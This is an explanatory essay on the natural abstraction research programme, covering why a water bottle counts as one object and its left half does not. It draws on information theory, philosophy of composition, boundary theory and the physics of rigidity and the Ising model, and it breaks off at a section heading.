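# Why a water bottle is a natural unit and its left half is not: natural abstraction and the boundaries of objects

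## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Natural abstraction is a research programme about why people, animals and machines divide the world into some things and not others. It belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. Its main authors are John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, and his collaborator David Lorell. They work on it partly because people are more likely to understand an AI system whose concepts resemble their own. Most of the examples are everyday things, such as a box of gas, a gear, a chair or a dog.

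In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (November 2025), Wentworth asks why people see a water bottle as one thing, while hardly anyone would count its left half as a thing in its own right, even though it is also a lump of matter. An ontology is a way of dividing the world into things. Wentworth calls any explanation of why agents prefer one ontology to another an "ontological foundation", whether the explanation is a loose story or a mathematical proof.

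A chunk is any set of matter that one might pick out, however arbitrarily, and its parts are the small pieces into which one divides it for analysis. A natural unit is a chunk that is useful to treat as one thing because of how the world is structured. Calling the bottle a natural unit means claiming that treating it as one thing is useful to many observers, and leaves open whether other chunks exist.

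Some chunks are such bad units that we learn little from them. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentioned a philosophers' object made of a random bit of Jupiter, a random bit of Mars and a random bit of a hat. He and Wentworth both thought it a bad abstraction. It is bad because its pieces lie far apart and nothing makes them move together. The left half of a bottle has neither defect, since it is solid and in one piece. It can be described with a single imaginary plane through the bottle's axis, and one can point at it or paint it red. Being small or part of something larger doesn't rule it out either, because the cap is smaller, is also part of the bottle, and is a good unit. The fact that English has a word for bottles but none for their left halves is itself part of what needs explaining.

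### Units, summaries and kinds

The example raises three questions that writers on the subject often conflate: which chunks are natural units, which quantities summarise a chunk, and which kinds of thing are natural. The contrast between the bottle and its left half concerns the first question.

A summary is the information about a chunk that matters for predicting things elsewhere. Wentworth told Filan that about six numbers give the position of a water bottle, although it holds a mole or so of particles. Three of the numbers give the bottle's location and three its orientation, which together are called its pose. Filan pointed out that the lid may be open or shut, and Wentworth allowed a few more numbers for that, probably fewer than six because the lid is attached to the neck. A short summary is not enough to make a chunk a natural unit, because the left half of a rigid bottle also has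 a pose of six numbers, and anyone who knows the bottle's shape can calculate either pose from the other. A test for natural units can still use the summary if the test is based on how the parts of a chunk come to share it and where the sharing stops.

Being a good unit is also different from belonging to a useful kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts categories that support predictions and explanations with classes such as the things that are both round and green. That class includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which have nothing else in common. A green tennis ball is a good unit even though it belongs to this useless class. Conversely, left halves of bottles are poor units but might make a tolerable kind, because each has half a neck, a curved wall and an open side, and someone who had examined ten could predict much about the eleventh.

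A reader of *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of the programme, complained in the comments that the theory groups particular objects, such as one rigid body, with general concepts, such as "tree". The complaint has some force, because *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal essay from the programme, applies the same mathematical tool to the position of one chair and to the general properties of dogs. The tool may well work for both, but showing that it works for dogs gives no evidence that it works for the boundary of a chair.

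### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts. First, the physical world contains chunks whose relevance to distant things can be summarised by a few quantities. Second, most human concepts refer to such chunks and summaries. Third, a wide range of minds, human or not, will arrive at roughly the same ones.

Most of what happens inside a chunk of the world never affects anything far away. Wentworth, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, therefore describes abstraction as summarising the information about a chunk that is relevant to distant parts of the world. This is a claim about physics, and one can accept it without accepting the claim about minds. Chan, Lang and Jenner, in *Natural Abstractions*, also separate the thesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from a mathematical thesis about what form those abstractions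 take. When Filan asked which minds the hypothesis covers, Wentworth answered that his mathematics did not yet address the question. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026) narrows the claim about minds by making agreement depend on shared physics, scale, senses and surroundings, while *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the idea that capable systems converge on one representation at all.

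The hypothesis is attractive because people learn words so easily. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* quantifies this. An image of one megabyte contains eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. A rule for the word "dog" must answer yes or no for each of them, which gives 2 to the power of 2^8,000,000 possible rules. One labelled example supplies at most one bit towards choosing among the rules, so a learner with no prior leanings would need about 2^8,000,000 examples. People need between one and five. They must therefore already have a very short list of candidate meanings in mind, and the list must be nearly the same from person to person. A smaller version of this problem arises with the bottle. A parent who points at a bottle also points at its left half, and a child cannot tell from the gesture alone which one the word means.

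The arithmetic is convincing about the list, but it doesn't show where the list comes from. People live in the same world, but they also have much the same eyes, hands and brains, and either fact could explain their agreement.

### Three sorts of answer

Wentworth classifies the foundations he knows of by whether they appeal to the structure of the environment, translation between world models, or the structure of minds.

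His example of an appeal to the environment is an ideal gas. Suppose an observer measures the molecules with great but imperfect precision. Each collision magnifies the error, and soon the only information in the measurements that helps with prediction is about a few lasting quantities, such as the total energy. This is true however clever the observer is, because the gas itself makes those quantities worth tracking. A similar answer for the bottle would identify a physical fact, about the bonds among its parts or the information that passes through its surface, that favours the whole over the half. The tests of local and global coupling, of information across a cut, and of Markov blankets (sets of variables that statistically shield a chunk from everything else) are ways to look for such facts. The hard cases, such as things with vague or shifting edges, show how far such facts hold regardless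 of the observer's question.

An appeal to translation starts from what an agent needs its concepts for. Words work only if speaker and hearer attach them to matching ideas. An agent also wants its later self, whose picture of the world will have changed, to be able to use its present concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that a certain kind of concept, a quantity called a natural latent, is guaranteed to translate between two observers who agree in their predictions. Natural latents provide one test based on translation, and condensation, a rival formal account of concepts, provides another. Tests based on translation overlap with those based on the environment, since *The Plan* also counts natural latents among its results about the latter.

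The appeal to minds is the least developed. Wentworth's sketch of it concerns neural networks, whose components pass information to one another through internal interfaces. He conjectures that the overwhelming majority of parameter settings that perform a task well use much the same interfaces, so very different training methods would produce them. He adds that this may be false. One commenter doubted that such interfaces would match human concepts, because people rearrange the relations among their concepts from one context to the next, which a fixed interface cannot do. Evidence on where people and neural networks draw boundaries is relevant to this sort of answer, but agreement among minds would still need an explanation.

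Another commenter proposed a fourth foundation, ease of understanding. Two computer programs can behave identically even though one is tangled and the other tidy, and even a superintelligent programmer would rather reason about the tidy one. Perhaps a description of the world that uses bottles is tidier than one that uses left halves. The commenter hoped for a measure of tidiness but did not have one, and without it the proposal only restates the question of why a bottle is a more natural unit than its left half.

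Wentworth would ideally like a proof that all the approaches pick out the same concepts, but that is some way off. *The Plan* lists several results about the environment and describes the work on minds as wide open. The classification leaves out the philosophical dispute over whether left halves exist, because a thing can exist without being useful to anyone.

### Probability and information, with coins and dice

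The formal tests rely on a few concepts, starting with the random variable, which is a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each. The result of rolling a fair die is a random variable with six values, each with probability 1/6. The probabilities may reflect only someone's ignorance. A die that has landed under a cup has a definite result, but that result is still a random variable for a person who hasn't looked.

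Entropy measures the uncertainty in a random variable. Its unit is the bit, which Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain by elimination: a fact that rules out half of the probability is worth one bit. To hear that a fair die shows an even number is to gain one bit. The information in an outcome of probability p(x) is log₂(1/p(x)), and entropy is the average of this over all outcomes:

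$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has none, and one that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. A fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity tells us about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Suppose X is the roll of a fair die and Y is whether the roll is odd or even. Learning Y reduces the possible values from six to three and the entropy from log₂ 6 (about 2.58 bits) to log₂ 3 (about 1.58 bits), so the mutual information is exactly 1 bit. Mutual information is the same in either direction, is zero when X and Y are independent, and never exceeds the smaller of their entropies. Unlike correlation, which captures only linear relationships, it captures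 any form of dependence.

Conditional independence is easiest to see with a bag that holds two bent coins, one landing heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Someone draws a coin without saying which and flips it twice. Before the first flip the chance of heads is one half. If the first flip comes up heads, the coin is probably the one that favours heads, and the chance of heads on the second flip rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.82. The two flips share about 0.32 bits. Now suppose that we learn which coin it is. The first flip has nothing more to tell us about the second, and the mutual information drops to zero. The flips are independent conditional on the coin:

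$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The symbol Λ stands for the identity of the coin. It is a latent, a quantity in a model that we infer from observations rather than observe directly.

A latent is easier to infer from more data. After a single flip, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain about which bent coin was flipped. Wentworth and Lorell work out a case with more data, in which a coin's bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The coin is flipped in two batches of 1,000. Without any data, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty is only 0.058 bits, and nearly all of it comes from coins so close to fair that the majority is a matter of luck. Different large batches of flips can thus give nearly the same information about something, even when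 a single flip is a poor guide to it.

Extra knowledge can also create dependence. Two fair dice are independent, but if we learn that their sum is even, a 3 on one means the other is odd, so the dice share 1 bit of information. A claim that two things are independent is therefore incomplete unless we specify what the observer already knows.

Latents can be everyday things as well as hidden quantities like a coin's bias. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an explanatory essay on the programme, points out that "balls in general" is a latent, and so is a particular ball, since an observer infers it from a stream of sights and touches. Probability theory also allows a latent for the ball's left half. A model with that latent could make exactly the same predictions as a model without it, so predictive success alone cannot distinguish a natural unit from an arbitrary chunk.

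## Do left halves exist? The philosophical debate about arbitrary parts

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether arbitrary parts, such as left halves, exist. Common sense doesn't settle the matter, though if left halves did not exist, it would be easy to explain why hardly anyone counts them as things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) gives the example of a pool table just before the break. Most people would judge that there are sixteen balls on it, and perhaps also that each ball has a top half and a bottom half. But few would include the halves and say there are forty-eight things on the table.

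### When do some things make up another thing?

In *When Are Objects Parts?* (1987), Peter van Inwagen asks what one would have to do to some non-overlapping objects to make them compose something. He calls this the Special Composition Question. Non-overlapping objects compose a thing if they are all parts of it and every part of it shares a part with at least one of them. The bricks of a brick house compose the house, and so do its north and south halves, if those halves exist. The possible answers are that such objects always, never, or sometimes compose something.

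Universalists hold that any objects whatsoever compose something. David Lewis gave the example of the trout-turkey, an object made up of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey, each still attached to the rest of its animal. The example assumes that halves exist, which follows from universalism. The atoms to the left of a plane through a bottle are some objects, so they compose something, and that something is the left half. Scattered objects like the trout-turkey are also a problem for tests based on information.

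Van Inwagen objects to universalism by considering the atoms that composed him ten years ago. His body has since replaced them all, and he supposes that they now form a thin shell about eight thousand miles across. If universalism is true, they still compose something. Universalists hold that the arrangement of atoms doesn't affect whether they compose a thing, and van Inwagen argues that it then can't affect which thing they compose. Universalism would therefore imply that the atoms still compose him, and so that he is now the shell.

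The argument depends on the assumption that a person is wholly present at each moment. Sider (1997), in *Four Dimensionalism*, defends the alternative, that things extend through time as they do through space. A universalist who accepts this can say that the man and the collection of atoms shared part of their histories and then diverged, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac without being the same road.

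Nihilists hold that particles never compose a larger object, so there are particles arranged like a bottle but no bottles. Van Inwagen objects that he exists and is not a particle. Even if nihilism were true, it would do little to distinguish the bottle from its left half, because nihilists would still have to explain why people have a word for particles arranged like a bottle but none for particles arranged like half of one.

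Most people would probably say that several things sometimes make up a further object, and then they have to say when. Van Inwagen considers four kinds of bond and rejects each as a general answer. Two people who shake hands are in contact, but he thinks it plain that no new object comes into existence. He thinks the same if their fingers suddenly become paralysed, so that nobody can pull them apart without injury, or if one of them has smeared his palm with a glue that bonds skin. In his view, even a surgeon who joined identical twins at the wrist, leaving no boundary between them, would not have created a third being.

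Van Inwagen admits that he cannot prove his verdict on the handshake. That verdict is easier to accept for people than for inanimate things. He grants that someone who builds a model of Salisbury Cathedral out of loose wooden blocks does seem to have made something.

Even if one of these bonds were the right answer, it would not exclude the left half, whose atoms touch and hold together as well as those of the whole bottle. Van Inwagen notes similarly that if contact is enough, an arrangement of six blocks contains at least seven further objects, because a few touching blocks within a larger clump also make a clump. To exclude the half, one would have to add that a chunk must not have the same bonds with anything outside it.

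Peter van Inwagen later argued, in *Material Beings* (1990), that objects compose something only when their activities constitute a life. On this view, neither the bottle nor its left half exists.

### The argument against arbitrary parts

The left half is a typical case of what philosophers call an arbitrary undetached part. According to the doctrine of arbitrary undetached parts, if a material object fills a region of space, then every sub-region that matter could occupy contains a material object that exactly fills it and is part of the larger one. Knauff (2007), in *Abstract Objects and the Doctrine of Arbitrary Undetached Parts*, quotes van Inwagen's examples from his 1981 attack on the doctrine, including the northern half of the Eiffel Tower and the middle two-thirds of a cigar that Uncle Henry is smoking. The doctrine is narrower than universalism because it covers only what lies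 within a single object, so on its own it doesn't imply that trout-turkeys exist.

Van Inwagen's argument is about Descartes, who loses his left leg. The leg is then destroyed. The argument has five premises:

1. Before the loss there was an object, D-minus, that consisted of all of Descartes except the leg. This follows from the doctrine.
2. D-minus still exists afterwards, since it has lost nothing that was part of it.
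3. Descartes still exists afterwards, since people can survive the loss of a leg.
4. Afterwards Descartes and D-minus are the same thing, since they fill the same place and consist of the same matter.
5. Beforehand they were different things, since they had different shapes.

These claims cannot all be true. If D-minus and Descartes are one thing after the operation, and each is the same thing it was before, then they were one thing before it. Van Inwagen concludes that D-minus never existed and that the doctrine is false.

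The puzzle dates to the third century BC, when the Stoic Chrysippus described Dion, a man who loses a foot, and Theon, which is all of Dion except that foot. Carmichael's *How to Solve the Puzzle of Dion and Theon* sorts the modern replies by what they deny. Roderick Chisholm denied that Dion survives, so on his view nobody survives an amputation. Michael Burke denied that Theon survives, which means that removing something that was never part of an object can destroy it.

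The most popular reply is to deny the fourth premise and accept that two objects can share a place and all their matter. Carmichael shows how strange this is with the example of a person who is about to grow an extra arm. Once the arm has grown, everything in the person except that arm would be a second object. Attaching something to an object can't create that object, so the second object must exist before the arm grows.

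One can also accept all five premises and deny that they conflict. *Paradoxes of Growth and Diminution* describes the view of defenders of temporary identity, who hold that things are identical only at a time. On this view, Descartes and D-minus were different before the operation and are identical after it, differing only in their histories, such as whether they once had a leg. Knauff's own solution is that "Descartes" sometimes means the man and sometimes his body, and that keeping the two apart removes the contradiction. Van Inwagen would reject this because he thinks philosophers who distinguish a man from his body have given "body" no clear meaning.

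The argument applies less directly to the bottle. If a chip breaks off the base, the bottle survives, and the part of the bottle that excluded the chip raises the same problem as D-minus. But if someone destroys the entire right half, the bottle probably doesn't survive, so the bottle and its left half would never have to be the same thing. The argument therefore counts against the left half only if either all arbitrary parts exist or none do. Van Inwagen believes this, even of the leg, because he thinks it would be arbitrary to accept the leg and reject D-minus. Parsons (2004), in *Dion, Theon, and DAUP*, argues that van Inwagen has instead rejected a "Remainder Principle", roughly that if a thing has a part then the rest of it is also a thing, and that this principle is independent of the doctrine.

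Carmichael defends the view closest to ordinary opinion, that people have feet but there is no such object as "all of Dion except his foot". Van Inwagen could reply by asking about Toeless, which is all of the foot except its big toe. If the foot lost that toe, it would coincide with Toeless, so at most one of them exists. Carmichael would then need a reason to say that the foot exists rather than Toeless.

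Carmichael answers that Toeless is an arbitrary choice. If it existed, there would be equally good objects in every other sub-region of the foot, and Toeless could not gain or lose any matter without coinciding with one of them. This is an important difference between Toeless and a foot, which survives having its toenails clipped.

This view would let us accept that the bottle's cap exists and deny that its left half does. But Carmichael admits that he has no general principle that implies feet exist without implying that things like Theon do too. He considers this a weak reason to doubt that feet exist, just as the lack of a definition of "chair" is a weak reason to doubt that chairs exist. That seems right as a defence of feet, but it gives us no way to tell ordinary parts from arbitrary ones unless we already know which are which.

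### The argument from vagueness

Lewis also argued that "sometimes" cannot be the right answer, and Sider later developed the argument. Korman, in *The Argument from Vagueness*, explains it with a hammer. Suppose the head and handle compose nothing while far apart and compose a hammer once firmly joined. A long series of tiny steps lies between these two states. Either the hammer comes into existence at an exact step, or at some steps it is vague whether the head and handle compose anything.

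It is hard to believe that there is an exact point at which parts form a new object, since moving two atoms a fraction of a nanometre closer together doesn't seem enough to explain why a new object exists. Vagueness seems harmless by comparison, since few people worry that there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald.

Sider's reply is that vague composition would make it vague how many things there are. Imagine a world that contains only the head, the handle and whatever they compose. If it is vague whether they compose a hammer, it is vague whether that world contains two objects or three. But one can write "there are exactly two" in the language of logic:

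$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\big(Cx \land Cy \land x \neq y \land \forall z\,(Cz \rightarrow (z = x \lor z = y))\big)$$

In words, there are two distinct concrete things, x and y, and every concrete thing is one of them. C restricts the count to concrete things, which leaves out numbers and sets. "Bald" is vague because speakers never decided which of many similar meanings it should have. "Every", "some" and "identical" don't seem to leave a similar choice open. If none of the words in the sentence is vague, the number of objects can't be vague either. Composition must then happen always or never, and anyone who believes in bottles must also accept their left halves and trout-turkeys.

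As Merricks (2005) explains in *Composition and Vagueness*, van Inwagen agrees with Lewis and Sider that restricting composition leads to vague existence, and that the vagueness lies in the world and not just in our words. But he treats this as a discovery instead of a refutation of restricted composition. Korman, who surveys many other replies, takes the same side in a footnote. He also argues that the position is less strange than it sounds, because it can be vague whether there is a hammer without there being an object that only half exists.

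Whoever is right about existence, the argument doesn't rule out a graded account of natural units. A chunk can become more or less useful to treat as one thing without changing how many objects there are. As someone slowly saws a bottle in two, the left half can gradually become a better unit, even if it existed all along.

### Granting that the half exists

Universalists believe in more objects than anyone talks about, so they have to explain why people pick out so few of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the "trog", an object that consists of a dog and a tree trunk. Sceptics about ordinary objects argue that we notice trees and not trogs because of convention and an innate tendency to perceive some things as single objects, and that neither has anything to do with which objects exist. Universalists can accept much of this, because they think trees and trogs both exist and our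 habits only determine which we notice. But the habits themselves might have a basis in the world, and Lewis thought that words, at least, had one.

Lewis's explanation relies on natural properties, such as mass and charge, which mark real similarities between things and which he ultimately derives from fundamental physics. As Koslicki explains in *Mereological Sums and Singular Terms*, Lewis held that our words are most apt to refer to things whose boundaries such properties mark clearly. The bottle does well by this standard because density and chemical composition change abruptly at its surface, where plastic meets air. The left half shares much of that surface, but nothing changes where the imaginary plane passes through the plastic.

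Koslicki doubts that natural properties are enough to determine which object a person means. She points out that a collection of undetached rabbit-parts contrasts with its surroundings as much as a rabbit does. Similarly, the two halves of a bottle, taken together, have exactly the same outer surface as the bottle. When someone points at a bottle, the contrast at its surface may rule out the left half alone, but it can't show whether the person means one bottle or two halves. Koslicki concludes that a theory of objects needs stricter requirements on how their parts are arranged.

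*Natural Objects* (2016) extends Lewis's idea from properties to objects. On this view, objects come in grades, with partless particles at the top, and the grade of a composite object depends roughly on whether the arrangement of its parts figures in the laws of some science. The left half can therefore exist but rank below the bottle. Whether it does depends on which laws we use. The laws of rigid-body mechanics apply to the left half as well, if we include the forces that the right half exerts on it.

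Smith and Varzi (1997), in *Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries*, look at the boundary instead of the object. A bona fide boundary follows a physical discontinuity or difference in quality, as the surface of a tennis ball does. A fiat boundary exists because people draw it, in thought or in law. Their examples include the border of Wyoming where it follows no natural feature, the equator, and the lines in a surgical atlas between the upper, middle and lower femur. Some objects have both kinds. The North Sea has real shores, but only convention separates it from the Atlantic, so Smith and Varzi class it as a fiat object. The left half of a bottle is a fiat object too, because its outer wall is physical but the face where it meets the right half is imaginary.

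Smith and Varzi argue that cutting an object doesn't uncover a surface that was already inside it. They are answering the objection that the face is real before the cut and merely hidden until a saw exposes it. They compare cutting to an oil drop that stretches, narrows in the middle and finally splits. The drop's outer surface changes shape until it becomes two surfaces. A sawn-off left half has a bona fide boundary all the way round, but the sawing created part of that boundary.

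This distinction fits the bottle and its left half well, but it doesn't always separate good units from bad ones. The Grand Canyon has a fiat boundary where it meets the air above it, yet it is still worth putting on a map. Smith and Varzi stress that people often have excellent reasons for drawing boundaries where they do, and that people fight wars over some of these boundaries. A bona fide boundary can also mark off a bad unit. Suppose a factory moulds a bottle in one piece, with green plastic on the left and clear plastic on the right. The line between the colours is a bona fide boundary, but the green half still can't move without the clear half.

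Smith and Varzi also concede that, in physical terms, even the surface of a solid body is a fiat boundary. A bottle consists of separate molecules, and its smooth surface is like a curve drawn through scattered data points. But some curves fit the data far better than others, so the bottle's surface and the plane through its axis may still differ in degree, and one would then want to measure that difference.

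Average contrast along the boundary barely distinguishes a bottle from its left half. If an empty bottle is treated as a plain cylinder with a base, 20 centimetres tall and 7 centimetres wide, with walls 0.3 millimetres thick, the dividing plane cuts only through plastic, and the imaginary face makes up about 0.3 per cent of the left half's surface. Everywhere else the half contrasts with its surroundings as sharply as the bottle does, so its average is almost as high. Requiring contrast at every point would exclude the half, but also the handle of a mug, which joins the wall without a seam and which everyone recognises as a part with a name. None of these philosophical accounts supplies a measure that can be calculated for any chunk and on which the bottle scores clearly better than its left half.

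## Local and global coupling: how bonds between neighbours make one body

One possible measure is how strongly the parts of a chunk constrain one another. An atom in the wall of a bottle exerts appreciable forces only on atoms within about a nanometre of it. Yet pushing the left side of the bottle also moves the right side, hundreds of millions of atoms away.

Parts are locally coupled when each directly constrains only its neighbours, and globally coupled when they all depend on the same small set of quantities, such as the bottle's position and orientation. The bottle has both kinds of coupling because the local constraints in a solid together produce global coupling, unlike those in a loose chain.

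### Counting constraints

The standard way to check whether local ties make a whole structure stiff dates to an 1864 paper by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, according to *Phonons and elasticity in critically coordinated lattices* (Lubensky, Kane and colleagues, 2015). Maxwell studied frames of bars that meet at freely turning joints, like the trusses of a bridge. He called a frame stiff if no two joints can move closer together or further apart unless some bar changes length.

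Each joint of a flat frame has two coordinates, and each bar fixes one distance and so removes one freedom. A stiff flat frame can still slide in two directions and turn, so three freedoms must remain. N joints therefore need 2N − 3 bars, and four joints need five. A square of four bars is one short and folds into a diamond, and a bar along one diagonal stops it from folding. In d dimensions the number of bars is

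$$N_B = dN - \frac{d(d+1)}{2}$$

In three dimensions, N joints need 3N − 6 bars, and the six remaining degrees of freedom are the body's position and orientation. Four joints need six bars, which form a tetrahedron. The eight corners of a cube need eighteen bars, twelve along the edges and one diagonal across each of the six faces.

The right number of bars is not enough if some are in the wrong place. Take two squares that share a side, with a diagonal in the left square. That makes six joints and eight bars, one fewer than the rule requires. A diagonal in the right square makes the frame stiff. A second diagonal in the left square also brings the total to nine, but it is redundant, and the right square still folds. *When is a symmetric pin-jointed framework isostatic?* (2008) gives the corrected rule for frames in space:

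$$m - s = 3j - b - 6$$

Here j is the number of joints, b the number of bars and m the number of independent ways the frame can deform. The variable s is the number of independent ways the bars can pull and push on one another with no outside load, as they can in a square with two diagonals. Each redundant bar adds one to s and leaves m unchanged.

A 25-gram bottle of PET, the usual plastic for drinks bottles, contains about 1.7 × 10²⁴ atoms, which have about 5 × 10²⁴ coordinates. If the bottle is rigid, six numbers and a fixed record of its shape determine all of them. Maxwell's rule doesn't apply directly to plastic, because chemical bonds resist bending as well as stretching, and Lubensky and colleagues note that bending forces require a modified count. But in plastic too, every constraint acts between neighbours, and together the constraints leave the whole bottle with six degrees of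 freedom.

The physicist P. W. Anderson used rigidity as an example of an emergent property, one that appears only when enough particles come together and are cold enough. According to his *Theoretical Paradigms for the Sciences of Complexity* (1989), a cluster of a few thousand atoms behaves only somewhat like a crystal. The left half of the bottle has more than 8 × 10²³ atoms, so it is no less rigid than the whole, and we can't distinguish the two by counting degrees of freedom.

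### A loose chain and a rigid body

In a chain laid loosely along a line, we can model each link's position as the previous link's position plus the normal spacing and a random step. The random steps are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Variances of independent steps add, so if we know where the chain starts, the position of the twenty-fifth link has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. Each link constrains the next equally tightly all along the chain, but the position of the far end is much less certain than that of the near end.

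The same thing happens in a row of atoms joined by springs. *Quantum versus thermal fluctuations in the harmonic chain and experimental implications* (Schönhammer, 2020) shows that the variance of the distance between two atoms in the row grows in proportion to both their separation and the temperature. Rudolf Peierls first pointed this out, and *Mermin-Wagner fluctuations in 2D amorphous solids* (Illing, Fritschi and colleagues, 2015) explains his informal argument for why a solid block is different. A cube has six shortest routes along its edges between opposite corners. All six must arrive at the same corner, so the errors along them can't accumulate independently, and the spread stays about as large as that of a single bond. In a sheet one atom thick, the spread grows only with the logarithm of the distance.

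Peierls's argument doesn't need atoms in a regular lattice, and much of the plastic in a bottle is disordered. Illing and colleagues tested this with disordered layers of microscopic beads and with simulations of between 1,000 and 16,000 discs. The slow logarithmic growth appeared in the disordered layers too. A bottle's wall is 0.3 millimetres thick, which is more than a million atoms, so it behaves as a three-dimensional solid even though it may look like a sheet.

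In a rigid body such as the block, the same pose mediates across every cut, while each cut through the chain has its own mediating link. Once we know the exact position of link 10, the earlier links give us no further information about the later ones, so link 10 mediates across a cut at that point. It doesn't mediate across a cut at link 20, because the position of link 20 still has a variance of 10 given link 10, and we could predict it much better from link 19.

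If L and R are the parts on either side of cut number k, and x is the position of the link at the cut, then for the chain

$$P(L_k, R_k \mid x_k) = P(L_k \mid x_k)\,P(R_k \mid x_k)$$

and the quantity after the bar changes with k. For the rigid body

$$P(L_k, R_k \mid \Lambda) = P(L_k \mid \Lambda)\,P(R_k \mid \Lambda)$$

with one Λ, the pose, for every k.

The second equation defines global coupling only if Λ meets two further conditions. First, Λ must be small. A list of all the links' positions would mediate across every cut in the chain, but it grows with the chain, whereas a pose is six numbers however many atoms there are. Second, each part must reveal Λ, at least approximately. Otherwise a few unrelated pebbles would count as globally coupled, since they are independent whatever we know. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy, the requirement that each part reveal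 Λ.

The parts must also lie some distance apart, because adjacent atoms jostle each other in ways that the pose doesn't capture. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this in several of their examples by choosing well-separated parts. Even then, the equation is only approximate for real plastic. *Emergent solidity of amorphous materials as a consequence of mechanical self-organisation* describes correlations between the stresses in distant parts of a disordered solid. In three dimensions, these correlations fall with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts them to an eighth.

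Whether the difference between the chain and the rigid body matters depends on how much precision we need. If the chain is on a lorry and we only want to know which town it is in, the position of any link is enough. A spread of 5 is then negligible, and the chain is as good a unit as a bottle. But if we want to thread the last link onto a hook, knowing where the first link is helps us little.

### How a magnet crosses the threshold

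Local coupling can produce global coupling abruptly. The standard example is the Ising model, which the physicist Wilhelm Lenz proposed in 1920 as a simple model of a magnet and gave to his student Ernst Ising to solve. *Origins of the Ising model* (de Oliveira, 2025) describes a row or grid of sites, each holding a tiny magnet that points up or down. Two neighbours have energy −J if they point the same way and +J if they don't, and magnets that aren't neighbours don't affect each other directly. An arrangement with total energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Neighbours therefore align more at lower temperatures.

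Ising solved the model for a single row in 1925 and found no overall magnetisation. The correlation between two magnets r places apart is

$$\left(\tanh \frac{J}{kT}\right)^{r}$$

At a temperature of 1 J/k, the correlation between magnets is 0.76 for neighbours but only about 0.001 for magnets 25 places apart, which share less than a millionth of a bit. A single break in the row reverses every magnet beyond it. A break takes 2J of energy however long the row is, and a long row has many places for one. *Landau free energy and the absence of spontaneous magnetization* (2026) derives the result differently, by showing that the most probable total magnetisation is zero at every temperature above zero.

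In 1936 Peierls proved that far-apart magnets on a flat grid can align without long-range forces between them. *The Ising model* (Külske, 2025) recounts Ising's earlier conjecture that such alignment would require long-range forces in higher dimensions, as it does in one dimension. If Ising had been right, the rigidity of a bottle would be just as hard to explain.

His proof starts with a large square grid whose edge magnets all point up. If a magnet in the middle points down, a closed loop must separate the region around it from the edge. Each unit of the loop's length adds 2J of energy, so a particular loop of length l has a probability of at most exp(−2Jl/kT). The number of possible loops of length l grows roughly as 3 to the power l. At low temperatures, the probability of each loop falls faster with length than the number of loops rises, so a magnet in the middle is unlikely to point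 down, however far away the edge is. A row of magnets is not protected in this way because a break in it is a single point.

In 1944 Lars Onsager found the exact energy and entropy of the flat grid, which change their behaviour at a temperature of

$$T_c = \frac{2}{\ln(1+\sqrt{2})}\,\frac{J}{k} \approx 2.269\,\frac{J}{k}$$

Above this temperature, up and down are equally common in a large grid. Just below it, at 2.2 J/k, about 89 per cent of the magnets point the same way, and at 2 J/k about 96 per cent do. Although each magnet interacts with only four others, two magnets a million places apart share about 0.58 bits of information at 2 J/k if we don't know which way the majority points. At 2.3 J/k they share practically none.

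Wentworth and Lorell use this model to show how a change in temperature can change which quantity summarises a system. Well above the threshold, distant patches are independent, so they share nothing to summarise. Below it, distant patches are independent given the direction of the majority, which can be read from any large patch, so the magnet is globally coupled through a single bit. Wentworth and Lorell similarly say that when a gas freezes, a pose and a lasting shape replace temperature and pressure as the summary of what its parts share. PET softens more gradually, over a range around 75 °C, but a bottle in an oven also stops being one rigid body.

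### Cloth, sand and liquid

Many everyday materials lie between a loose chain and a bottle. The threads of a cloth resist stretching but hardly resist bending. If someone holds one corner of a one-metre-square cloth, the opposite corner can be anywhere within about 1.4 metres of it. If two people pull the cloth taut, moving one corner immediately moves the other, but only while they keep pulling. Treating a cloth as a unit therefore works well for tracking which room it is in but poorly for predicting where each fold will lie.

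The grains in a heap of sand can push one another but can't pull. Lubensky and colleagues describe spheres crowded into a fixed volume until they just begin to resist compression. At that point they barely resist shear, the sideways sliding of one layer over another, but their resistance to shear grows with the number of extra contacts. Ground coffee in an unopened vacuum pack is as hard as a brick because the pressure of the outside air holds the grains together, but the same grains pour once someone cuts the pack open.

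A liquid strongly resists compression but yields to shear. If the bottle is full and sealed, the water goes wherever the bottle goes. But a quick twist of the bottle about its axis leaves most of the water behind, and friction with the wall takes many seconds to bring it up to speed. The water thus shares the bottle's location much more reliably than its orientation. Water molecules also constantly change neighbours, so two drops that are side by side now may soon be far apart.

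Handling the material doesn't always reveal these differences. When someone carries a full bottle slowly across a room, the bottle and its water together are a good unit, because neither the lag of the water nor the flexing of the plastic affects where the bottle ends up.

### How long a push takes to cross

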